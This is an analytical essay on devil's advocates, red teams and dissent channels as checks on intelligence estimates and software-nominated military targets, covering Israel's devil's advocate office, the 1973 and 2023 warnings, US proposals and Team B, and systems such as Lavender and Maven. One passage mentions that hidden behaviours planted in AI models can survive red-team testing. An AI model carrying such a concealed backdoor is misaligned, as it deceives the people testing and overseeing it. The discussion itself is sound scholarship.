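# Devil's advocates and red teams as checks on intelligence conclusions and machine-nominated targets

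## What are devil's advocates, red teams and machine-nominated targets?

Devil's advocates and red teams are people an organisation assigns to argue against its own conclusions. Intelligence services and armed forces use them because analysts who have settled on a view tend to fit new evidence to it, and few junior officers will contradict a commander unasked. The best-known example is an office inside Israeli military intelligence, which Israel set up after the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973.

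A machine-nominated target is a person or object that an armed force puts forward for attack because software scored, classified or ranked it. Such targets are much newer than devil's advocates and red teams. A mistake at the nomination stage can put a civilian on a strike list. Whether people assigned to disagree could catch such mistakes depends on what they would be challenging and how long they would have.

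### People whose job is to disagree

The Vatican created the original devil's advocate in 1587, according to *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security*, when it designated an *advocatus diaboli* to argue against each candidate for sainthood. In intelligence work, a devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against a prevailing conclusion, whatever they themselves believe. Everyone involved knows that the argument is an assignment, which protects the advocate from blame but may also make the argument easier to dismiss.

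A red team is a group, separate from the staff, that challenges a plan or conclusion or reasons as the adversary would. A headquarters planning an attack might ask its red team to play the defender and look for the response the planners least want to face. A dissent channel is a formal way for people who actually disagree, rather than were assigned to, to put their objections before senior decision-makers. The US State Department has run one since the Vietnam War.

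"Dissent body" here means any standing office, team or channel of these kinds, as opposed to a single exercise. After the 1973 war William Colby, then the US Director of Central Intelligence, proposed a permanent arrangement for devil's advocacy. The proposal led to neither an office nor a directive, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, though its lessons fed into the Red Cell that a later director created after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

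Analysts can also challenge their own conclusions with structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures meant to expose weak reasoning. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* teaches a set of them as a remedy for ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. One that matters for targeting is the key assumptions check, in which analysts list the assumptions behind a conclusion and test each one. For example, analysts who conclude that a neighbouring state will not attack until it has new bombers are assuming that its leaders believe they need the bombers. They should then check what evidence supports that assumption.

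Software developers use "red teaming" to mean attacking an AI model, for instance with hostile inputs, to find out how it misbehaves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the phrase this way in *AI Decision Support Systems*, where they warn that hidden behaviours planted in a model can survive such testing. An army may want both kinds of red team, but one that attacks a model learns how the software fails, while a military red team asks whether the staff should believe its own conclusion. Here, "red team" without a qualifier means the military kind.

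### An estimate and a targeting decision

Dissent bodies such as devil's advocates and red teams developed around estimates, which are intelligence judgments about what an adversary can or will do. In the autumn of 1973, for example, Israel's analysts had to tell their government whether Egypt and Syria would go to war. Such a question has only one answer at a time. Analysts can spend weeks on it, and a small number of senior people read the result. If a devil's advocate casts doubt on the estimate, the analysts can revise and reissue it within days.

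Targeting involves a stream of much smaller judgments, such as that a house belongs to a rocket unit or that a man commands a platoon. Each is an estimate that only a handful of people may review, and they have less time to do it. US planners need about 72 hours of lead time to organise aircraft and crews for planned air strikes, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), while a target that appears unexpectedly may leave minutes or hours. A strike also cannot be undone. Investigators may learn a good deal from the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but too late to help the people who were inside.

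Some decisions behind machine-nominated targets still resemble intelligence estimates. A few senior people decide, once, what counts as a target, what evidence is enough, and what level of confidence the software must reach before it nominates anyone. There are few such decisions, and there is usually time to argue about them.

### How a target moves through the US system

The United States publishes more about its targeting procedure than most countries do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an edition of US targeting doctrine that the military has since replaced, describes a cycle of six phases, some of which can overlap. A planned target passes through the cycle roughly as follows.

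**Development.** Analysts start from an adversary's systems, such as its air defences or fuel supply, and work down to single facilities, people or pieces of equipment. The doctrine defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary, so the central claim about any target is what it does, such as that a warehouse holds missiles or a router carries launch orders. The analysts collect the evidence in an electronic target folder and note what they expect an attack to achieve. When the folder meets a set standard, the entity goes on a list of candidates.

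In target vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Of all the steps, it comes closest to a dissent body, since people outside the nominating staff review the claim and may object. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may serve both civilian and military purposes, reasoning that vetting everything would overload the agencies. The agencies' answers "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target".

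The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) includes an example of a vetting record, in a fictional folder for a shipping company that serves as a front for terrorists. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, concurs with the comment that the staff should relabel an "Unidentified Area" on the target graphic as a "Recreation Area" and add it to the collateral damage considerations, which the folder lacks. The folder records this useful objection, of a kind that might save lives, under a vote in favour.

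**Target validation** is the check that striking a target is lawful and serves the commander's objectives. A board or similar body compares each candidate with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Candidates that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking them. A target bank is a stored list of approved or candidate targets. Staff keep a separate no-strike list for protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites.

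**Legal review.** The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, advises on the law and the rules of engagement throughout this sequence rather than at a separate step, and lawfulness is one of the tests at validation. Trained staff also estimate how many civilians a given weapon is likely to harm. If the expected harm exceeds a limit for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

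**Approval.** The services' commands nominate targets from the lists, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked draft. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in the operation, approves, rejects or changes the draft. Planners draw a cut line at the rank where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. Under the doctrine, the intelligence agencies should also get another chance to raise concerns, especially when considerable time has passed since validation. Buildings can change hands in that time, leaving the information in a target's folder out of date.

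The unit plans the strike, and during execution the staff must check that the target still matters, that its location is accurate and that they have positively identified it. For targets of opportunity, the same work happens faster, usually within the current 24 hours, in steps called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence for these targets but accept that staff may know them in less detail.

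**Assessment.** After a strike, analysts judge the physical damage, the loss of function, the performance of the munitions, the collateral damage and whether to strike again. The assessment section of the 2016 standard folder has headings for these, but none for whether the target was ever what the folder described. An analyst assessing loss of function might still notice that the target never had that function.

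### How software nominates a target

Software has helped with this work for decades, for example by detecting objects in the sky for air defence crews. Older programs followed rules that a person wrote, so the same input always gave the same output and an engineer could trace why. Newer ones find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*.

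This kind of software takes in data such as phone records, drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports. It scores each person or object by how closely they resemble examples that its makers labelled as targets. It nominates those that score above a threshold someone has set, and a person then approves or rejects each nomination. A score of 85 out of 100 means an 85 percent chance that the nomination is right only if someone has checked the scores against the facts and adjusted them to fit.

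The most detailed account of a system like this is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli program, which cited six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of Gaza's population and rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Sharing a messaging group with a known militant could raise the rating, and so could changing phones or addresses often. Officers chose and adjusted the rating at which a person was nominated as a target, and lowering it gave them more names. A human still approved each name, but the sources called this check cursory.

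The Israeli military disputes this. In a statement to the *Guardian* that month, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. If Lavender only cross-references, then analysts make the nominations and the reasons for each should be on file. But if the officers are right, many nominations came from a threshold, and anyone challenging the list would have to start with how it was set. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that outsiders without privileged access can hardly establish what part such a system played in a particular use of force.

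Gospel, a second Israeli system, deals mainly with buildings and other structures. The military has been more open about Gospel, and in late 2023 publicly described it as a tool that automatically extracts intelligence and recommends targets to a human analyst. The stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. A match is evidence of accuracy only if the analyst identified the target independently, because an analyst who started from the recommendation may have accepted it without checking.

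Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds, is broader than either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco treat it as the leading US example of AI-enabled decision support. Such software combines sensor reports, imagery, intelligence and logistics data into one picture, produces suggestions for each user and automates some of the steps that carry out a decision. An officer directing artillery might get a list of likely threats in order of priority, with the units best placed to fire on them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. The staffing comparison doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct, and a smaller staff also means fewer people examining each one.

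Palantir says that its software supports its military customers' decisions, and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. It has also said that it had no part in Lavender or Gospel. American commanders describe the division of labour similarly. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran.

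Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that a human formally authorises the strike, but argue that this ensures less human control than it seems to. In their hypothetical case, analysts ask a system for targets and receive a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. The analyst picks from that list, so the software has already shaped the choice. They add that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover this kind of decision support. A ranked list may have no explicit threshold, but in practice the cutoff is the rank where the staff stop reading or the munitions run out.

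### Correct and mistaken nominations

A wrongful nomination, or false positive, is a civilian or civilian object listed as a target. A missed threat, or false negative, is a real threat that analysts dismissed or failed to see, and the attack of 1973 is the classic example. Identifying either error requires the ground truth, meaning the facts against which a nomination is judged right or wrong. In an invented example, software scores 10,000 people, of whom 500 are fighters, and nominates 600.

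| Ground truth | Nominated | Not nominated |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter (500) | 450 correct nominations | 50 missed threats |
| Civilian (9,500) | 150 wrongful nominations | 9,350 correctly left off |

Precision is the share of nominated targets that are correct, here 450 out of 600, or 75 percent. The software wrongly nominates fewer than 2 percent of civilians, yet civilians make up a quarter of the list because they outnumber fighters 19 to 1 in the population. If officers raise the threshold and the list shrinks to 300 names, 285 of them fighters, precision rises to 95 percent, but the number of missed threats rises from 50 to 215. With the same software and data, reducing one kind of error increases the other, and whoever sets the threshold chooses the balance between them.

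The 90 percent accuracy that Abraham's sources claimed for Lavender is precision in this sense. Such figures usually come from a sampling audit, in which someone checks a random part of a list to estimate the error rate of the whole. The check needs a source of ground truth, which in war is harder to find for mistaken targets than for mistaken estimates. If an estimate misses an invasion, the error is obvious within days, but if a strike kills a man whom the software rated as a fighter, the military may go on counting him as one unless somebody investigates who he was.

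## Has Israel's devil's advocate office changed any conclusion?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together on 6 October 1973, and within hours it was obvious that Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence (Aman) had misjudged the threat. Its analysts had seen Egyptian troops gathering along the Suez Canal and concluded that they were there for an exercise. They reasoned that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers or missiles that could reach deep into Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called these assumptions "the conception".

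At least one officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov of the intelligence section of Israel's Southern Command, wrote on 1 October that the exercise might be cover for an attack across the canal, and he wrote a second paper two days later. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, left the warning out of the command's reports because it contradicted the view at headquarters. The head of Aman learned of it only after the war.

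Dissent from more senior people had little more effect. In practice, Aman's estimate was the only intelligence Israel's leaders based their decisions on, according to an account published by INSS, a research institute in Tel Aviv. The defence minister's main forum excluded the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, which held a different view. Leaders also did not receive important reports in raw form, and the interpretation Aman's researchers added often stripped the reports of their meaning. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) recounts that Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, gave the government a correct warning, which it did not heed.

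Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission recommended that Gedaliah no longer hold an intelligence post, but it put much of the blame on Aman's dominance over national assessments. According to Roll, the commission also recommended that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser from outside the military, that the Foreign Ministry's research unit be strengthened, that the Mossad have its own analysts, and that Aman keep to military questions.

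Aman set up a devil's advocate office, which is not on that list, within its own ranks after the war. According to Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), the army also told its regional commands to write assessments that would compete with Aman's, and the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, formed analysis departments.

The post of intelligence adviser was never firmly established. Kuperwasser says that the agencies threatened to isolate anyone who held it, and that prime ministers did not want a go-between. Roll, drawing on Zamir's memoir, adds that two powerful ministers did not want the change to give Yitzhak Rabin, who became prime minister in 1974, authority over intelligence, and that Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel.

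The devil's advocate office has lasted five decades, perhaps partly because creating it required so little change at Aman, which kept the leading role that the commission had criticised and added a few people to challenge its papers.

### How the office works

The office's formal name, Makhleket HaBakara, means roughly "review department". Israelis know it better as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning that the opposite is more likely. In *פרקליט השטן* (*The Devil's Advocate*, 2023), a history of the office, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza call "review" an unfortunate name. It sounds mechanical, and in Hebrew it shares a root with "criticism", which leads people to expect a contrarian who is wise after the event. (This Siman-Tov is not the lieutenant of 1973.)

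Sternberg and his co-authors had access to internal Aman documents, some still classified. Kobi Michael summarised the book in January 2024 in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*. The book comes close to an authorised history, since the head of Aman wrote an introduction and gave the authors an award for creative thinking.

Kuperwasser headed Aman's Research Division, whose papers the office criticises, for five years until June 2006. By his account, the office regularly writes papers against the analysts' assessments. Its memos go directly to the Director of Military Intelligence and all major decision-makers, so no superior in between can hold them back as Gedaliah did. The office also takes up subjects on its own initiative, writing about radical changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely, to explore other assumptions and worst cases.

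Kuperwasser writes that the staff are experienced officers who are known for unconventional thinking and respected by the analysts. He had run a large part of the system, so he had an interest in presenting it well. But the only powers he describes are to write and distribute memos, and a recipient can read a memo, disagree with it and do nothing.

Any Aman analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo against their own department's conclusions. Analysts seldom write one, although Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not criticise those who do. He suggests this may be because the official assessment already includes their views. Analysts may also expect repercussions that their seniors do not see, and the low number of memos fits both explanations.

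The office is much smaller than the organisation it checks. Sternberg and his co-authors describe a growing gap between the two in the material each can read, subject expertise and technical skill. They also point to increasing trust in quantification and automation, and to algorithms whose workings outsiders cannot see. A few officers cannot reread everything Aman's analysts have read, so they must choose their subjects. If they cover many, analysts may dismiss them as superficial, but if they specialise, they may miss the next surprise in another subject.

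Aman's assessments are also hard to argue against. According to the book, they are often unclear about how firmly they make a claim, or they run several arguments together, so the devil's advocate has to work out what a conclusion is before he can oppose it. To give an invented example, an analyst who has written that Hamas is "generally" deterred "at this stage" can answer almost any criticism by saying that the assessment allowed for it.

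The founders wanted the office "to shock, upset, shake, and destabilize". According to Michael's INSS review, this approach damages relations with the researchers and may lose the office its place in the discussions where analysts form their views. The office then has less chance to react to events as they happen, and its papers may omit things that people said or did in meetings its staff did not attend. Sternberg and his co-authors therefore recommend more dialogue with the analysts, so that criticism does not feel like a personal attack, but they rightly want to keep some confrontation. A devil's advocate who settles every objection privately gives decision-makers no reason to doubt what they read.

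How well the office works depends heavily on who heads Aman, its Research Division and the office itself. According to the book, the office was more effective when the head of Aman trusted the person running it. This judgement is plausible, but it rests on a small number of working relationships. It means that the office does best under a chief who is already willing to hear that his estimate is wrong. A chief who is confident in the estimate can weaken the office by not listening, without changing its rules.

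Michael reports that Tamir Hayman, a former head of Aman, decided to make the office a civilian body, which might free its staff from worrying about their next promotion. Attempts to create similar bodies in the Mossad and Shin Bet had little success, as did a plan for one covering all the agencies.

In the winter of 1985, the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* reprinted "The Imperative of Criticism", an article from an Israeli military journal by an officer named only as Lieutenant Colonel Shmuel. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, the article explained why Israel had set up its devil's advocate office, how the office worked and what its success depended on.

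### The record before 2023

In the book, four people who had led the office or held senior posts there each recount an episode from their service: the withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000, a missile attack on an Israeli ship in 2006, the discovery of a nuclear reactor in Syria, and the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010. Michael's review presents these as dilemmas of the job rather than as a list of successes.

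During the 1999 election campaign, Ehud Barak promised to withdraw Israeli troops from southern Lebanon. Aman's leaders warned that withdrawing without an agreement with Syria could bring attacks on northern Israel. Eyal Pascovich wrote about the office's work in this period in a 2018 article in *Intelligence and National Security*. In the abstract, which Red Teams' *The Devil’s Advocate in Intelligence* reproduces, he writes that a devil's advocate is meant to encourage doubt among both analysts and decision-makers. An office could do that without changing any conclusions.

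The Lebanon case shows how hard it is to tell whether the devil's advocate office has changed a conclusion. Barak had committed to withdrawing before he became prime minister, so no Aman paper, from the researchers or from their critics, is likely to have caused the withdrawal. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that had fought the occupation, abducted three soldiers at the border within months, but a full war came only in 2006. People who had predicted attacks and people who had predicted relative quiet could therefore both claim to have been right.

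The withdrawal also brought the office close to judging Israel's own policy. Some commanders wanted it to examine the army as well, but its remit eventually narrowed again to Aman's research, working methods and organisation.

The 2006 case is clearer. On 14 July, at the start of the war with Hezbollah, a missile hit an Israeli navy ship off Lebanon and killed four sailors. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system, because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such a weapon. The devil's advocate had argued, based on intelligence reports, that Hezbollah did have Iranian missiles of this kind, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*.

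Leiden Security and Global Affairs gives this as one of the best-known instances in which the office's opinion "made an impact". But the navy did not accept the warning, and the ship sailed with its defences off. The episode is good evidence that the office could find an important error in the prevailing view, but poor evidence that it could get anyone to correct the error, even when that only required turning on a system the ship already carried.

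With the Syrian reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007, the danger was instead that a mistaken conclusion would have led Israel to bomb some other kind of building. A devil's advocate in such a case looks for the best innocent explanation. If he finds none that fits the evidence, his work is still useful, but a count of changed conclusions would miss it.

The Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 surprised Israeli intelligence, although the office's self-chosen papers are supposed to explore radical changes of this sort. A paper on the fall of a neighbouring government, written in a calm year, would have competed for attention with dozens of more urgent papers, and a reader could have agreed that the government might fall one day and still done nothing about it.

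None of these cases includes a documented instance of Aman dropping a conclusion after the office argued against it. Such reversals may have occurred, but if analysts softened a draft after the office criticised it, readers of the final paper would see only the softer version, and the record of the exchange would be classified. Failures are easier to find because, after a surprise attack, journalists and investigators look for anyone who predicted it. Sternberg and his co-authors saw internal papers and judged the office indispensable, but they wrote a book about it and so are not its most neutral assessors.

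### What the office wrote in September 2023

By 2023 Aman had held for years that Israel's power to retaliate deterred Hamas, the armed group governing Gaza, and that Hamas's leader there, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. Aman's chiefs said so publicly months before the attack. The politicians shared this view and, according to Roll, did much to create it. It suited a policy of leaving Hamas in charge of a contained Gaza, which also gave the government a reason not to negotiate with the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank.

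In late September the head of the devil's advocate office argued that the estimate was wrong. He later described what he had done in a letter dated 3 December 2023, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reported in English. He made the argument four times:

| Date in 2023 | Form | Audience |
|---|---|---|
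| 21 September | Written note | Decision-makers in the army and government |
| 26 September | Written note | Decision-makers in the army and government |
| 26 September | Speech | Aman's annual strategic assessment session |
| 27 September | Argument in a weekly debate | The head of military intelligence |

His central claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel. He argued that Hamas was responding to deep changes in the region that threatened its position, above all progress towards normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, and signs that its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering.

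On 7 October, ten days after the last of these arguments, thousands of Hamas fighters and other gunmen broke through the Gaza border fence. They killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages.

The officer was right that Hamas would act soon. In the passages Channel 12 quoted, he did not give a date or predict a mass raid on Israeli towns and army bases. "Confrontation" could describe a few days of rocket fire, which Israel had handled several times. A general who fully believed the note might have moved more air defence batteries south and still left the fence thinly guarded.

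The account also comes from an interested party. The officer wrote his letter two months after the attack, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had reason to show that they had seen it coming. Still, others could easily expose some of the letter's details if they were false. He named dates and meetings, and he said the notes went to all senior decision-makers, who would have known if they had not received them. Roll expected an official commission of inquiry to study the evidence thoroughly, but none had been formed when he wrote in June 2025, and he described the government as reluctant to form one.

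The army published part of its internal review in early 2025. According to Roll's summary, the review found that belief in deterrence kept Aman's officers from reading the signs of an attack that Hamas had been planning for years. They had contradictory information, even in the last hours, but did not use it to challenge their assumptions. The officer's notes complicate this finding a little, because they show that someone at Aman did challenge the assumption about Hamas's intentions. But in the quoted passages the officer argues from Hamas's motives and does not mention its preparations, while the signs that Aman misread, including reports from the soldiers who watched the border, were mostly about preparations. A paper that combined the motives with those signs would have been far harder to rebut.

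### Why the notes did not change the estimate

Neither the letter nor The Times of Israel explains why decision-makers discounted the warning. They may have been used to such warnings. The office's job is to argue against the estimate, so a busy reader learns little from the mere fact that it has written a memo.

In an invented example, a general puts the chance of an attack in the next month at 2 percent. The office warns him before 60 percent of attacks, but also in 30 percent of quiet months, so its warning should raise his estimate only to about 4 percent. The same warning from an analyst who warns before only 40 percent of attacks, but in just 2 percent of quiet months, should raise it to about 29 percent. The office's warnings are weaker evidence of an attack, even though it catches more attacks, because it also warns in so many quiet months.

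This reasoning covers only the fact that a warning arrived. A general can learn much more by reading the argument and checking it against other intelligence. Repetition can also be informative. The head of the office pressed the same point four times within a week, which should have stood out if it was unusual. Readers could have judged this only if somebody had tracked how often the office pressed a theme and how often it turned out to be right.

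A second explanation is that the office lacked power. It could send its notes to every senior reader, but it could not order more surveillance of Gaza, put troops on alert or require Aman to publish an answer. More authority might have helped, but officers with a stronger claim on commanders' attention did not get their way either. In May 2023, five months before the attack, Southern Command's intelligence officer, who was responsible for the sector, warned that Unit 8200, the army's main signals intelligence unit, was devoting too little effort to Gaza. According to Roll, nobody fixed the problem.

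Roll also writes that more authoritative figures decisively rejected dissenters before the attack. In 1973, at least one senior figure had held a different view for months, but the head of the devil's advocate office in 2023 seems to have had no ally of that rank. Shin Bet, which shared responsibility for assessing Gaza, did not supply a rival view either, and its own review found that it had largely failed to read the signs. The Agranat Commission had hoped that more agencies would mean more opinions, but several agencies held the same view of Gaza.

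The remaining explanation is that the argument was too general to act on. The text supports this explanation best, since a brigade commander could not decide what to do on a particular night from a claim that Hamas would "soon" start a "confrontation". But the 2006 missile warning named a weapon that a particular enemy held, the remedy was obvious, and the navy still did not act. A more specific note in 2023 would have been more useful to anyone inclined to believe it, but it might not have persuaded the others. They had concluded that Hamas did not want a war, and would probably have dismissed the details of an attack plan as something Hamas would not carry out.

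The evidence does not allow a confident ranking of these explanations, and they probably worked together. People can more easily discount a general argument when it comes from someone paid to make it, and discounting it harms nobody's career if nobody has to answer it. The lack of any duty to answer is the easiest of these to change. Aman's chief could be required to state in writing, within days, which evidence would prove the devil's advocate right and who was looking for it. In 2023 that might have shifted the dispute from Sinwar's state of mind to what his men were training for.

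### Whether the office should be judged by results

According to the INSS review, Sternberg and his co-authors hold that the office succeeds if it encourages competition over how to interpret the evidence, even when its warnings go unheeded or its assessments turn out wrong. Competition forces the researchers to sharpen their work and to make its assumptions clear to themselves and their readers.

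There is a good argument for this standard. A devil's advocate opposes the prevailing view whether or not it is wrong, and the prevailing view is usually right. Judged by accuracy alone, the office would look bad in most years, and its head would learn to object only when he was nearly sure of being right, like any other cautious analyst. A well-reasoned challenge can also fail to persuade because the reader has other evidence or has built a policy on the opposite view. Israel's leaders had built such a policy by 2023, which was hardly the office's fault.

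Any result can meet the standard unless someone specifies what competition should look like. Competition should leave traces even when the challenger loses, such as a caveat added to the estimate, a list of signs that would show Hamas was no longer deterred, or a request to collect more intelligence on Gaza. The army's review instead found that officers did not use the contradicting evidence to test their assumptions. By the book's own standard, the office therefore seems to have failed in September 2023, although its head did what his post required.

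This also weakens an argument that Kuperwasser made in 2007. Critics had long wanted to move national assessments out of the military because they thought its conformity would stifle disagreement. Kuperwasser replied that the existing structure had no downside in practice, and that Aman had tools to protect diverse views, including the devil's advocate office and the "different opinion" memos. Aman still had these tools in 2023, and they gave one officer a way to put his disagreement before the country's leaders, but they did not make Aman as a whole less certain. Roll does not say that another body should take over Aman's role, but thinks Israel should examine the question thoroughly.

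### The reforms since October 2023

Three years after the attack, the army described what it had changed, according to Ynetnews. Military intelligence says it has adopted a culture of built-in self-doubt and daily scrutiny. Its analysts look for what it calls "signals from reality", fragments of information that do not fit the prevailing expectation. Minority assessments get more prominence. Analysts rely less on "reassuring indicators" and more on objective "warning indicators" of what an enemy is preparing. A new warning centre, known by the Hebrew acronym TMUNA, combines intelligence from all fronts into one picture.

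Several of these changes directly address the failures of 2023. Warning indicators focus attention on preparations, which the officer's quoted argument left out. If analysts have to record each report that does not fit the prevailing assessment, a devil's advocate can cite the accumulated reports instead of arguing from motive alone. The drawback is more false alarms, because analysts who give less weight to reassuring signs will also warn more often in quiet months.

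The description also comes from the army itself, which could easily announce a culture of self-doubt without having one. Dozens of active intelligence reservists, including lieutenant colonels, have written to Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the government, alleging that the army has silenced dissent and failed to reform since the attack. Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that they also accuse it of clinging to outdated concepts. Their letter may describe the directorate before some of the changes took effect, and like the devil's advocate's letter, it comes from people with a grievance. But reservists who move between civilian life and the unit are well placed to notice whether daily habits have changed.

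The changes that Ynetnews lists include none to the devil's advocate office, such as a larger staff, a higher rank for its head or a right to a written reply. The army is emphasizing doubt among all its analysts, which might do more than a small office can. But Sternberg and his co-authors argue that a culture of criticism cannot exist without an institution devoted to it. The reforms also include a new unit that uses artificial intelligence to collect and process unstructured information. Aman's analysts will therefore have even more material behind their conclusions, and if the office has not grown, its few staff will have more to check.

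## What have US analytic red teams and dissent channels achieved?

The war that led Israel to create its devil's advocate office also surprised the United States. On 4 October 1973, two days before the attack, the US agencies jointly reported that major fighting was unlikely "for the immediate future". On 27 October William Colby, the new Director of Central Intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that the agencies had given no clear warning and needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". Colby agreed with Kissinger's remark that the problem was more in interpreting facts than in finding them.

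### Colby's plan for a devil's advocate

Colby's staff tried devil's advocacy before anyone had designed a procedure for it. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, the deputy who ran the staff, had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. By November the staff had used the role three times, once against a paper on Soviet détente policy. Graham was particularly interested in estimates that every agency endorsed year after year, and he suggested adding an annex to them with a dissent labeled as artificial.

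The staff's review division finished a formal proposal in November 1974. It had interviewed past and present managers of analysis because it thought a permanent devil's advocate could not work without their cooperation. Most of the managers opposed having one. They thought challenge was most useful early, among the analysts drafting a paper. Some said an advocate known to be playing a role would drift towards extreme positions, and many papers for the White House had deadlines too short for a formal argument. One national intelligence officer (a senior specialist who oversaw estimates on a region or subject) asked what anyone could do with the advocate's case except tell policymakers to worry about it.

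Some managers did accept the idea for cases in which the less likely outcome would seriously harm the United States. The proposal's options ranged from one temporary challenger to an office as large as the whole corps of national intelligence officers. According to the proposal, managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect on the analysis.

Richard Shryock, who headed the review division, wanted the advocate to correct analysts rather than show policymakers a second opinion. He had led several inquiries into intelligence failures and blamed them on preconceptions, colleagues reinforcing one another's views, and absorption in the daily news. He thought the right challenger was someone who did not read every scrap of intelligence and so saw the question differently. Israel's office, by contrast, sends its papers straight to decision-makers. Shryock's version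 would irritate analysts less, but they could ignore the advocate without anyone above them knowing.

George Carver, Colby's deputy in charge of the national intelligence officers, replied in February 1975 with a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are. He thought a formal devil's advocate would confuse policymakers, and that his own officers could get a full debate by chairing their meetings properly. Carver was defending his own organisation, and a devil's advocate does not need to assume the majority is always wrong. If analysts cannot tell in advance which of their confident judgments are mistaken, it makes sense to test all the important ones, even though most tests will find nothing. Carver conceded that near-unanimous papers, and papers bearing on vital interests, needed particular care.

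General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise the same month. It involved no standing office. Instead Carver, or whoever held his post, would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate when an interagency paper met any one of these conditions:

- it was unusually significant for US interests and policies;
- its judgments were clearly controversial;
- its estimates, if wrong, would probably have very important and adverse effects on US attitudes and policies.

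The advocate would stay with the paper from start to finish and collect the views of people who really disagreed. Where a mistake could cause very serious damage, the advocate and the national intelligence officer would both report in writing to Colby or to the board of agency heads. The officer would also have to report the main disputes and how far his committee had considered contrary opinions. This would have given dissenters some assurance that somebody senior knew of their objections and how the majority had dealt with them.

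The plan had two weaknesses. First, Carver, who would decide when to appoint an advocate, thought the role unnecessary. Second, the mistaken judgments of October 1973 were in watch reports and daily bulletins, which analysts produced too quickly for a senior officer to follow each one from start to finish. Those judgments were also not controversial in Washington, and only the condition about the consequences of being wrong would clearly have applied to them.

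No record has surfaced that Colby accepted or rejected Wilson's plan.

### Team A and Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, mounted a more aggressive challenge. It believed that the annual estimates understated Soviet progress in nuclear weapons, and in August 1975 it proposed a "competitive analysis". Colby put the board off, with the unanimous support of the agency heads, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976. The agencies' analysts became "Team A". The board helped choose three groups of outside experts, together called "Team B", to examine the same data and see whether it supported different conclusions.

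Two of the outside groups studied Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes a real exchange of views between these groups and the agencies' analysts, and the committee judged the groups' contribution constructive. Their questions had fairly definite answers, and the groups drew little attention outside government.

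The remaining group examined Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led it, and Graham, who had promoted devil's advocacy under Colby, took part. The committee found that the group's members all came from a single segment of opinion, which predetermined the result. They spent much of their time attacking old estimates, although the agreement was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The agencies made things worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Somebody then leaked the dispute to the press, which published garbled, one-sided accounts.

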